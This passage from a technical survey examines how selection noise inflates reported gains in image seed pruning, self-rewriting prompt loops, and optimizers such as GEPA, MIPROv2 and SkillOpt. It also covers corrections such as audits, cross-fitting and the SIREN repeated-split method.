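which is the same as four complete pictures. The baseline is therefore best-of-4. The budgets match in model evaluations but not quite in time, because the extra scoring makes pruning 5 to 13% slower.

Early scores are informative because a picture's layout forms early. The best of eight seeds survives the first cut about 80% of the time, and the best of four survives the second about 90% of the time. Pruning should help less with fine details, which appear late.

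This study has the strongest check of the three because people judged the results. For each method and generator, three annotators judged by majority vote whether one picture for each of 553 GenEval prompts matched its prompt. Each cell below gives the average ImageReward, which guided the search, followed by the share of pictures that people judged to match. DSearch is a competing method that branches repeatedly from partly denoised pictures.

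| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | −0.16, 43.1% | 0.43, 53.1% | 1.05, 78.7% |
| Best of 4 | 0.66, 59.4% | 1.10, 68.2% | 1.34, 83.1% |
| DSearch | 0.78, 51.4% | 1.19, 64.9% | 1.14, 82.4% |
| Seed pruning | 0.83, 62.4% | 1.22, 71.3% | 1.38, 84.1% |

Best-of-4 improved human judgements by 16.3 and 15.1 points on the two older generators, so a large part of the benefit of seed search is real on those models. It gained 4.4 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is close to the margin of error.

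On the two older generators, DSearch beat best-of-4 on ImageReward, the selection score, but did worse in human evaluation, by 8.0 and 3.3 points. It also scored lower than best-of-4 on GenEval for both generators. A comparison based only on ImageReward would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

The additional gain from pruning is less certain. In human evaluations, pruning beat best-of-4 on all three generators, but by only 3.0, 3.1 and 1.0 points. With 553 pictures per method, the margin of error for each difference is about 4 to 6 points if we treat the samples as independent, and somewhat smaller if we account for the shared prompts.

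The gain in human evaluations is at least consistent in size with the gain on ImageReward. Pruning added 15 to 21% to best-of-4's improvement on ImageReward and 18 to 23% to its improvement in human evaluations. On GenEval, pruning added 30% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 16% with SDXL and nothing with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where both methods scored 74.7%. Guimarães and Perona found that once ImageReward is high, raising it further does little for GenEval, so the strongest generator has the least to gain from a better search.

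## Language models rewriting their own instructions

An instruction is reused on new requests, unlike a picture chosen for one request, so luck on the selection items no longer helps it. Hu and Tang measured how much of the gain disappears when a language model improves its own instruction step by step. Their experiments, and nearly all the others in this section, measure task accuracy, so they show how selection noise distorts a reported gain but not whether such searches make a model better aligned.

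### How the loop works

One model both solves the tasks and rewrites the instruction. In the main experiments it is a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which is small and no longer current. The loop starts from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." Each generation then has four steps:

1. The model reads the current instruction, called the incumbent, along with a description of the task and four items it got wrong.
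2. It writes four rewrites of the instruction.
3. It answers every item in the selection set with each rewrite.
4. The best-scoring rewrite replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

The loop runs for 20 generations. Like most such systems, it reuses the same selection items throughout, either 16, 64 or 256 of them. With 16 items, a run takes 4 × 16 × 20 = 1,280 evaluations. Another 600 held-out items are used to measure how good an instruction really is.

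There are three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer required. In Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems used in the best-of-N experiments.

### Shared and candidate-specific error

A rewritten instruction's measured gain is its score minus the current instruction's score on the same items. Items that the model gets right under both instructions, or wrong under both, cancel out, so the noise comes only from items where the results differ. If v is the variance of the difference on a single item, the measured gain over n items has a standard error of √(v/n). In these experiments v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2.

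Hu and Tang split this noise into two parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + candidate-specific error

All four rewrites are compared with the same incumbent, so they share the error in its score. If the incumbent scored too high by chance on the selection items, all four look worse than they are. This shared error doesn't affect which rewrite ranks first, but it does affect whether that rewrite appears to beat the incumbent. The candidate-specific error makes one rewrite look better than another when they are equally good.

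Suppose v is 0.15 and each part accounts for half the variance, roughly the split that Hu and Tang found. With 16 items, each part has a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The best of four equally good rewrites then scores about 7 points (1.03 × 6.8) above their average through luck alone. With 256 items, the lead is 1.8 points.

Lucky scores matter because most rewrites do not improve the instruction. Hu and Tang scored every rewrite from some runs on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC it helped at least 75% of the time. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. When 16 items were used to select the winner, between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the other rewrites was real.

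The model predicts the average overstatement well for rewrites accepted in the first generation, before any items are reused. With 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points and the actual figure was 9.1. With 64 items, it predicted 3.8 and the actual figure was 3.2, and with 256 it predicted 1.3 and the actual figure was 0.1. Its predictions for single settings were much less accurate. On Banking77 with 16 items, it predicted 7.0 points and the actual figure was 12.9, though that average covers only four acceptances. The model also needs a prior for how good rewrites tend to be, which Hu and Tang took from separate pilot runs.

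### Luck that accumulates on reused items

Reusing the selection items lets luck build up from one generation to the next. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 7.6 points in generations 1 to 3, 11.8 in generations 4 to 10 and 13.6 in generations 11 to 20. With 256 items, it was 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7 points over the same ranges.

An inflated incumbent is also harder to replace. If its score is 13 points too high, a rewrite that is truly 5 points better will usually look worse, unless it benefits from the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and it can block both bad rewrites and good ones. Consistent with this, rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points with 16 items, less than the 9.7 points given by the model for fresh items.

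Drawing new selection items in every generation would remove the inherited luck, but it made the result worse in a small test on TREC. With 64 items and three runs per version, loops with fresh items accepted 33 rewrites and gained 14.4 points on held-out items, while loops that reused their items accepted 16 and gained 21.3. When most rewrites are harmful, every fresh comparison is another chance to accept one by mistake. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with fresh items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

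### Results of the pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the main study, which used eight random seeds for each combination of model, task and set size. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool of items, so the size of the selection set changed only the accuracy of the scores. Each cell below gives the held-out gain over the starting instruction, followed by the final inflation, both in percentage points.

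| Model and task | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7, 17.3 | 18.5, 8.0 | 24.2, 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0, 16.6 | 19.8, 5.4 | 20.4, 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6, 13.2 | 0.0, 5.3 | −0.5, 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5, 19.6 | −1.1, 12.2 | 3.1, 4.9 |

Inflation fell in every setting as the selection set grew. The difference in inflation between 16 and 256 items was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). In the Banking77 loops with 16 items, scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

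Larger sets produced better instructions only on TREC, where the gain was 10.5 points higher with 256 items than with 16 for the smaller model and 6.4 points higher for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so it could easily be noise. A more accurate score helps only if some of the rewrites are good. In the pilot run for Banking77, none of the 1.5B model's first rewrites and only 4% of its later ones were improvements.

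The larger set in the TREC comparison also gets 16 times as many evaluations, so the comparison does not show that 256 items are the best use of a fixed budget. For the 7B model, 64 items produced 5.8 of the 6.4 extra points.

#### Starting from a good instruction

Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, the model gained 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77 at every set size. The first generation produced 90 to 112% of the final gain, so the other 19 generations added little.

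Hu and Tang then restarted the loop from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced. This is closer to practice, since few companies deploy a one-sentence prompt. With 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. These averages cover eight runs per version. Hu and Tang added four of the eight after seeing the results of the others, so the significance tests on the combined runs are only exploratory.

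### GEPA and MIPROv2

Widely used prompt optimizers search differently but also choose by a score on a reused set of items. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer that keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a parent at random from prompts that have the top score on at least one validation item, favouring those that lead on more items.
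2. It runs the parent on a small batch of training items, and a language model reads the logs and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the rewrite beats its parent on the batch, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. The validation set is therefore a selection set.

GEPA's published gains are measured on separate test sets, so luck on the validation items does not inflate them. Agrawal and colleagues report that the average score on six benchmarks rose by 12.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 9.6 with Qwen3 8B. Most of these benchmarks measure task accuracy. PUPA comes closest to measuring an alignment outcome, because it tests whether a system can delegate work without exposing private information. The GPT-4.1 Mini score on PUPA rose from 78.6 to 94.5.

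Hu and Tang asked how far someone who runs GEPA can trust the validation scores in its log. They used Qwen3.5-4B to solve the tasks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the prompts, and a budget of 1,000 evaluations. Each cell gives the gain on the validation set, followed by the gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs.

| Task | 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
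| TREC | 38.8, 19.2 | 24.4, 19.3 | 15.9, 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8, 1.2 | 7.5, 2.4 | 2.9, 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2, −0.9 | 3.4, −0.8 | 1.0, −0.4 |

With 16 validation items, the reported gain was twice the real one on TREC and more than 15 times the real one on Banking77. On TREC, the reported gain was 19.6 points too high. Of those points, 14.1 came from the winning prompt's inflated score and 5.5 from the starting prompt, which happened to score too low on the same items.

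The real gain hardly depended on the size of the validation set, probably because the budget was fixed and a smaller set left more room for search. GEPA attempted 38 to 45 rewrites per run with 16 items and only 3 to 5 with 256, and the extra attempts seem to have made up for the noisier selection. The pattern held when Hu and Tang raised the budget to 2,250 evaluations. On TREC, the reported gain was then 45.0 points with 16 items and 17.0 with 256, while the real gains were 18.5 and 19.0. A small validation set can therefore be sensible for search even when its scores greatly overstate the gain.

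MIPROv2 separates the search from the choice more cleanly. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the earlier version, MIPRO. MIPRO writes a fixed set of candidate instructions and worked examples, then searches among them with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick promising combinations to test next.

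Hu and Tang had MIPROv2 choose among 16 proposed instructions in 24 trials. The proposals were almost identical for both sizes of validation set, so the difference in results comes mainly from the accuracy of the scores. On TREC, the held-out gain was 5.8 points with 16 validation items and 11.4 with 256, and the larger set did better in all five runs. On Banking77, the instructions chosen with 16 items scored 1.6 points lower than the starting instruction on held-out data, despite a gain of 5.0 points on the validation set.

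Very small sets also produce ties, because with 16 items each answer is worth 6.25 points. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for first place. MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the starting prompt.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

If a loop accepts too many bad rewrites, an obvious response is to demand stronger evidence. Hu and Tang compared the simple rule of accepting any higher score, known as greedy acceptance, with three alternatives:

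- **The McNemar test** counts the items that only the rewrite gets right and those that only the incumbent gets right. The loop accepts the rewrite if the difference is significant at the 5% level.
- **Select-then-confirm** picks the best rewrite on half the selection items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- **The Bayes gate** shrinks each measured gain using a prior from pilot runs, and accepts the best rewrite only if both its measured gain and its shrunken gain are positive.

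The Bayes gate helped with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The gate avoided this loss mainly by accepting a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. It was no better at separating good rewrites from bad ones, since 59% of the rewrites it accepted were harmful, compared with 58% under greedy acceptance.

Over whole runs with 16 items, the gate finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below. Both differences are less than two standard errors, so they may be noise, but neither method showed a benefit. The McNemar test clearly did worse on TREC, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

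The McNemar test accepts few rewrites because a rewrite must win at least five of the 16 items, a gain of 31 points, even if it loses none. The chance of five coin flips all favouring the rewrite is 3.1%, while the chance for four is 6.3%, which is above the 5% limit. In eight runs on TREC with the smaller model, the test accepted only two rewrites. It kept out the harmful ones, but it also rejected most of the early rewrites that produce the real gains. The final inflation was 5.9 points instead of 17.3, and the held-out gain was 6.3 points instead of 13.7.

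Lock-in may also explain why the other rules did not help. An incumbent with an inflated score is hard to beat, so greedy acceptance already accepts fewer candidates in later generations, and a stricter rule has fewer mistakes to prevent. Hu and Tang suggest this as a possible mechanism but did not isolate it. Acceptance rules also add no evidence, and select-then-confirm makes each comparison noisier because it splits 16 items into two sets of eight.

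### Shrinkage and the 64-item audit

Correcting the reported gain is easier than correcting the choice of rewrite. Hu and Tang compared three estimates of the gain after 19 generations: the loop's own score, a shrunken version of it, and an audit. For the shrunken version, they estimated the reliability of the scores from the loop's records and used it to shrink each accepted rewrite's lead over its generation's average. For the audit, they scored only the starting instruction and the current one on items the loop had never used for selection. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection items. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference, in points, between each estimate and the gain on 300 other held-out items.

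| Estimate | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 32 items | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage brought the average error close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It removed too little on Banking77 and GSM8K and too much on TREC, where it treated part of the large real gains from early rewrites as luck. Under greedy acceptance, the average error in a single setting ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

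Shrinkage removes too little because it estimates noise from the spread of the rewrites' measured gains within a generation. An incumbent's accumulated luck on reused items shifts the measured gains of all four rewrites by the same amount, which leaves the spread unchanged, so shrinkage does not correct for it.

The audit avoids this problem because it uses new items. With 64 items, it requires a tenth as many evaluations as the loop's 1,280 and cuts the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still almost as large as the average real gain in these runs, 6.2 points, so an audit of this size can expose a false claim of a 20-point gain but cannot confirm a gain of 5 points.

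The audit also needs more items as the selection set grows. For loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own score had a typical error of 4.7 points, while a 64-item audit had a typical error of 6.7 points.

#### Items needed to detect a gain of 2 points

The audit results give an estimate of v, the per-item variance. The typical error of 5.7 points combines the noise of 64 audit items with that of the 300 items that stood in for the truth:

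0.057² = v × (1/64 + 1/300)

This gives v of about 0.17, which is within the range that Hu and Tang report. For a gain of 2 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, the number of items must be

n = 0.17 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,600

Even then, a true gain of 2 points would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below 2 points as above. Detecting it 80% of the time requires replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the required number of items to about 3,300. Scoring two instructions on that many items takes 6,600 evaluations, about five times as many as the whole 16-item search.

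The number of items needed depends heavily on how often the two instructions lead to different results. If v is 0.03, about 600 items give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Larger gains also take far fewer items to confirm. With v at 0.17, a 5-point gain takes about 530 items.

### Checking the formula on GEPA and SkillOpt

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the keep-if-better rule to a skill, a document of procedures that an agent reads before starting a task. The method limits the number of edits per step and accepts the edited skill only if it scores strictly higher on a selection set. The published gains, like GEPA's, were measured on separate test items. With GPT-5.5 in direct chat, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 23.5 points higher than with no skill and 8.6 points higher than with human-written skills.

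Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran both optimizers on two models that they hosted themselves. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and the MATH-500 problems. To judge whether luck could explain a reported gain, they calculated

noise scale = σ/√n × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the per-task differences from the starting prompt, n is the number of selection tasks and k is the number of candidates. For GEPA on HotpotQA, σ was 18.1 points, n was 100 and k was 9, so the noise scale is 1.81 × 2.10 = 3.8 points. For SkillOpt on MATH-500, with σ of 24.0, n of 50 and k of 20, it is 3.39 × 2.45 = 8.3 points.

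The last factor is the large-N approximation from the first section, which overestimates the expected maximum for so few candidates. The exact value is 1.49 standard deviations for 9 candidates and 1.87 for 20, which gives 2.7 and 6.3 points. Giummarra and colleagues also simulated the best of k candidates by removing any true improvement from the real per-task differences and resampling them. The table shows all four runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points. The held-out change uses the same measure as the reported gain.

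| Run | Shortcut | Exact | Resampled median | Reported gain | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 7.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 6.0 | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.0 | +0.4 |

The exact values are almost identical to the resampled medians, with a small difference because the median of such a maximum is slightly below its mean. The shortcut's estimates are 31 to 75% too high. SkillOpt's gain of 6.0 points on MATH-500 is almost exactly what the exact formula predicts from luck on average, but well below what the shortcut predicts. Only GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was above the 95th percentile of the resampled values, and it was the only gain that mostly remained on held-out problems.

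This agreement confirms the arithmetic, but both calculations assume that the candidates' errors are independent, even though every candidate is compared with the same starting prompt. If half the noise variance is shared, the exact figure for SkillOpt on MATH-500 falls from 6.3 to 4.5 points, which makes luck a less convincing explanation for a gain of 6.0. The held-out score is better evidence than either version of the formula.

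Even on held-out problems, a gain can come from completing answers and formatting them acceptably rather than from better mathematics. On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt raised the share of answers marked correct by 5.6 points, with 18 problems changing from marked wrong to marked right and 4 changing the other way. Giummarra and colleagues inspected the 18 and found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. In 12 of them, the original prompt had led the model to use up its output limit without giving a final answer. In the other 6, the original answer was mathematically correct but in a format that the scorer rejected. Testing on new problems could not reveal this, because the same scorer graded them.

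#### Luck in the starting score

The largest reversal came from SkillOpt on HotpotQA with the second model, Qwen3.8-27B. The selection score rose by 15.6 points, but the held-out score was 3.2 points lower than with the plain prompt. Inflation of the winner's score does not explain this, since the final skill scored 77.6 on the selection tasks and 78.9 on held-out ones. The unusual score was the starting one, which was 62.0 on the selection tasks, while the plain prompt scored 82.2 on held-out tasks. This 20-point gap is too large for sampling noise over 100 tasks, and its cause is unclear. Rescoring only the winner would have missed the problem, which is why Hu and Tang's audit includes the starting instruction.

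Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, found that low starting scores also inflated the gains reported for agents. They ran the optimizers GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam on long tasks such as customer service and business workflows. All runs started from the same hand-written skill and used at most 30 tasks for selection. Across 16 learned skills, average held-out success was 0.1 points higher than with the starting skill. The gains previously reported for GEPA and SkillOpt, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, were 3 to 17 points.

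To see what gains selection alone could produce, Zhou and colleagues simulated null runs, in which every candidate was identical to the starting skill. For GEPA and SkillOpt with DeepSeek, the null runs reached the reported gain 56 to 94% of the time. But each of the actual optimizer runs had measured its gain from the lowest of the starting skill's two or three recorded scores. When the simulation drew the starting score at random, the null runs reached the gains reported for customer service only 2 to 17% of the time. Selection among candidates was therefore unlikely to produce those gains without an unluckily low starting score.

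Agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so running the same task again provides new evidence. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a rule that accepts any higher score accepted 24 to 41% of unchanged candidates. Requiring the higher score to repeat in a second run cut this to between 6 and 17%, and the rule still accepted 55 to 94% of edits that truly solved two more tasks. These figures are for single decisions, where Hu and Tang's stricter rules also looked good. A second run also doesn't correct for luck in which tasks are in the selection set.

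The learned skills also made the agents read about 16% more input text per task, so even equal success took more compute. The learned skills did improve results in some cases. For example, with GPT-6-Luna as the agent, all three optimizers beat the hand-written skill on business workflows by 4.2 to 6.4 points.

When GEPA and SkillOpt started from the three words "Solve the task." instead, they gained 19.4 and 18.3 points on the same workflows. Both ended at about the level they had reached from the hand-written skill. SkillOpt's published gain of 23.5 points is also measured against having no skill. Hu and Tang's loops with Qwen3.5-4B made nearly all their progress with the first rewrite of a single sentence. A method can therefore show a large held-out gain over a bare starting point and almost no gain over a competent one.

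## Repeated splits in benchmark scores and toxicity detection

Hu and Tang checked rewritten instructions on hundreds of extra labelled items, which many testers do not have. If the shop has only 100 labelled messages, it can either choose a prompt using all 100 and report an inflated score, or set 50 aside for the final test, which makes both the choice and the final score less accurate.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes searches for better prompts for language-model judges that check AI-written clinical notes. The searches used 20 consultations to decide which new prompts to accept, and the judge's accuracy on those consultations rose by five to seven points. The gains did not appear on 47 held-out consultations, but that set was also small. The unchanged starting prompt scored anywhere from 53.1% to 64.9% on the same held-out pairs in different runs, so the test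 could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting, one of the corrections Berman and colleagues compared, uses every item for both choosing and scoring, but never for both at once. Suppose the shop tries three prompts on its 100 messages and counts each prompt's correct answers in each half of the messages.

| Prompt | First 50 | Last 50 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
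| A | 44 | 39 | 83 |
| B | 40 | 41 | 81 |
| C | 38 | 40 | 78 |

1. On the first half, A is best. Its score on the last half is 39 out of 50, or 78%.
2. On the last half, B is best. Its score on the first half is 40 out of 50, or 80%.
3. The cross-fitted estimate is the average, 79%.

Choosing a prompt and scoring it on all 100 messages would give 83%. The 79% is what the shop gets on average when it picks the best of three prompts using 50 messages.

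The shop would still deploy A, which did best on all 100 messages. A choice based on 100 messages is usually a little better than one based on 50. In the shop's 16-prompt search with independent errors, the winner's expected accuracy is 81.6% if the shop chooses on 100 messages and 81.2% if it chooses on 50. Five-fold cross-fitting narrows this gap by choosing on 80 messages and scoring on the other 20, five times, which gives an expected accuracy of 81.4%.

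Cross-fitting is also more precise than a single split. A final test on 50 messages has a sampling error of 5.7 points, which cross-fitting over two halves lowers to about 4.4 points with 16 equally good prompts.

*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compares the options on a related problem, correcting a classifier's outputs with 200 labelled samples. Average accuracy over 20 runs was 64.9% when the researchers reused the same samples at both stages, 68.2% with a 50/50 split and 70.2% with five-fold cross-fitting. They were fitting a model rather than choosing a prompt, so the figures illustrate how wasting data lowers accuracy but don't measure the size of the winner's curse in prompt search.

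The result of one split depends on which items fall into which half, so testers often repeat the split and average. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) reports that repeated splits make small benchmarks much more stable, and that stability often keeps improving well beyond the first few splits. Its experiments include fine-tuning, where each split produces a newly trained model. Repeated splits help less with prompts for a frozen model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that a prompt normally produces the same answer to an item in every split, so splitting only keeps the choice of prompt separate from its score. Repeating the split also takes almost no extra computation, because the shop can run every prompt on every message once and reuse the results for any number of splits.

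### Evaluating the tuning procedure

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, build a reporting method called SIREN on repeated splits. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who studied public leaderboards.) They argue that the thing to evaluate is the whole tuning procedure, not the prompt that happened to win:

procedure's score at budget B = expected score, on a new item, of the prompt that the tuner returns with budget B

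The expectation averages over the development items the tuner might receive, the tuner's own random choices and the new items. This is the right quantity for a company choosing between tuners or deciding how much to spend on one, because the company will run the tuner again. If it has already picked a prompt, it needs that prompt's score instead.

SIREN starts when the search has ended:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the tuner kept.
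2. Score every candidate on a separate pool of items that the tuner never used.
3. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
4. Turn the candidates' results on the scoring part into weights that add up to one. A rule called the selector does this, giving more weight to higher scores.
5. Use these weights to average the candidates' results on the held-out part.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, usually ten times, and average the results.
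7. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates how much the result would vary with a different pool.

The bootstrap in step 7 works on items rather than splits because the splits reuse the same items. An item changes the score directly when it is in a held-out part and changes the weights when it is in a scoring part. SIREN adds up both effects over all splits to get one contribution per item. It then multiplies each contribution's deviation from the average by a random normal number, sums the results and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the sums gives the interval. This takes milliseconds and needs no new tuning runs.

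Two theorems support the interval. They treat the shortlist as fixed and assume the items are independent draws with scores between 0 and 1. They also require the numbers of systems, budgets, candidates and splits to stay fixed as the pool grows, and each part of a split to remain a constant share of the pool. The selector must be smooth, so that a tiny change in scores causes only a tiny change in weights. Picking the single best candidate breaks this condition, because a tiny change in scores can change which candidate is picked.

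Under these conditions, the first theorem shows that the estimate's error is approximately a sum of one contribution per item. The error is also approximately normal if the covariances of the contributions converge as the pool grows. The second theorem shows that the bootstrap intervals have the right coverage in large pools, for all systems and budgets at once, if the calculated contributions approach the true ones.

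The intervals describe how the same frozen shortlist, with the same selector and splits, would perform on a new pool. They exclude the variation from rerunning the tuner, which could produce a different shortlist, so they don't capture all the uncertainty in the procedure's score.

### SIREN in simulations

In simulations with known true scores, the 95% intervals contained the target 93.9 to 95.9% of the time, across pools of 100 to 2,000 items and shortlists of 2 to 10 candidates. Going from one split to five narrowed the intervals by 22%, but going to ten narrowed them by only another 4%. This is consistent with the models being frozen, since extra splits only rearrange the same answers.

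Another simulation shows why the selector has to be smooth. With two candidates of nearly equal quality, intervals for a rule that always picks the higher scorer covered their target as little as 89.8% of the time. The winner changed from split to split, and the bootstrap underestimated the resulting standard deviation by up to 15%. With a smooth selector, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

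Xu and colleagues also compared systems whose candidates were all equally good, using 500 items. Choosing and scoring on the same items overstated the result by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and 4.0 points with 50. The expected maximum predicts 1.6 and 4.3 points, after removing the variation in item difficulty that all candidates share. A system with 50 candidates therefore scored higher than an equally good system with 3 candidates in 94% of trials, only because it had searched more. SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points, but this is a weak test of its selector because a plain average of equally good candidates would also have been unbiased.

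### Eleven models on MMLU-Pro

The main experiments measured task accuracy on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. The tuners were random search, which kept ten candidates, and the MIPROv2 optimizer from the DSPy programming framework, which kept six. Xu and colleagues ran both tuners on each subject with eleven open-weight models and four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, for 176 combinations. The tuners used 100 questions, and the evaluation pools had 1,251 questions for Math and 1,101 for Law.

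The table compares SIREN with two other ways of reporting the result. One gives the best candidate's score on the whole pool. The other takes ten splits and, for each, picks the single best candidate on one part and scores it on the other. Each cell is the average difference, in points, from a reference value.

| Subject and tuner | Best on the pool | Best in each split | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
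| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The reporting method often changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. The best score on the pool matched the reference in 109 of the 176 combinations, the best score in each split matched it in 135, and SIREN matched it in 167.

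For GLM-4 on Math with DSPy and 3 million tokens, the default prompt scored 25.5% and the best tuned prompt scored 25.7%. Both held-out estimates were below the default, at 24.6% when picking the best prompt in each split and 25.2% with SIREN. Luck is a plausible explanation for the 0.2-point gain.

For Phi-3.5 on Math with random search and 500,000 tokens, the default scored 19.2% and the best tuned prompt scored 23.4%. SIREN gave 17.4%, again turning a gain into a loss. But picking the best prompt in each split gave 23.5% on held-out questions, so the gain was not luck, and the reversal came from SIREN's selector.

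#### A selector that hardly selects

SIREN used a softmax selector with a temperature (1/β) of 1, which weights candidates by the same formula as soft best-of-N. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a perfect candidate gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that gets everything wrong.

Realistic differences in the candidates' scores barely change their weights. If one of ten candidates scores 32% and the other nine score 20%, the best candidate's weight is 11.1%, compared with 10% under equal weights. The weighted score is 21.3%, and the plain average is 21.2%. SIREN therefore estimates roughly the score the shop would get by deploying a random prompt from the shortlist.

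In a much similar case from the experiments, with Qwen2.5-7B on Math using random search and 500,000 tokens, the best prompt scored 32.4% on the pool. Picking the best prompt in each split gave 32.3% on held-out questions. SIREN gave 21.3%.

The reference value comes from applying the same selector to 100,000 random splits of the same table of scores. SIREN's estimate is close to this value, which shows that ten splits are enough to approximate that calculation, but not that the result predicts the deployed prompt's accuracy. In a further test on Philosophy and Economics questions, the reference value for the tuned result was below the default in 40 of 44 combinations. Poor candidates may have pulled down the average, so this is not good evidence that the tuners' chosen prompts were worse.

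The appendix of *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* compares each method with the expected result of its own selection rule. In this comparison, the best score on the pool was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Both had the correct direction in 165 of 176 combinations. But the check treats the candidates' scores on the pool as their true scores, so it cannot detect luck in those scores.

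The split-based results give a better estimate of the effect of luck. Averaged over the table, the best score on the pool is 1.85 points above the reference, while the best prompt in each split is 1.04 points above it on held-out questions. Some of the 0.8-point drop comes from choosing on only half the pool. The remaining 1.04 points, more than half of the apparent bias, come from comparing the best prompt with a nearly average one.

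Xu and colleagues also compared the softmax rule's score with that of the prompt the tuner actually returned, using Law questions, Qwen3-8B and the smallest budget. In 20 complete reruns of the tuner, the softmax rule scored 32.03% on new questions and the returned prompts scored 32.38%, a gap of 0.35 points. In a separate experiment with ten reruns, the scores were 34.40% and 35.20%, a gap of 0.80 points. These gaps are small, but the Qwen2.5-7B result shows that the gap can reach 11 points when the shortlist contains poor prompts.

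A lower temperature would bring the estimate closer to the deployed prompt. The temperature has to be about 0.007 to give one candidate 20 times the weight of another that scores two points lower. The theorems still hold at that temperature, but the weights change sharply near a tie, and the approximation behind the intervals needs a larger pool. A team that will deploy only its best prompt should pick one prompt in each split and treat the interval as too narrow if the winner often changes.

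### The lowest of several group scores

Repeated splits separate the choice of prompt from its score, but some scores involve a second selection. Developers of toxicity detectors often report the worst-group score, which is the accuracy for whichever language or group of people the detector is least accurate on. They do this to avoid a system that works well on average but badly for a minority.

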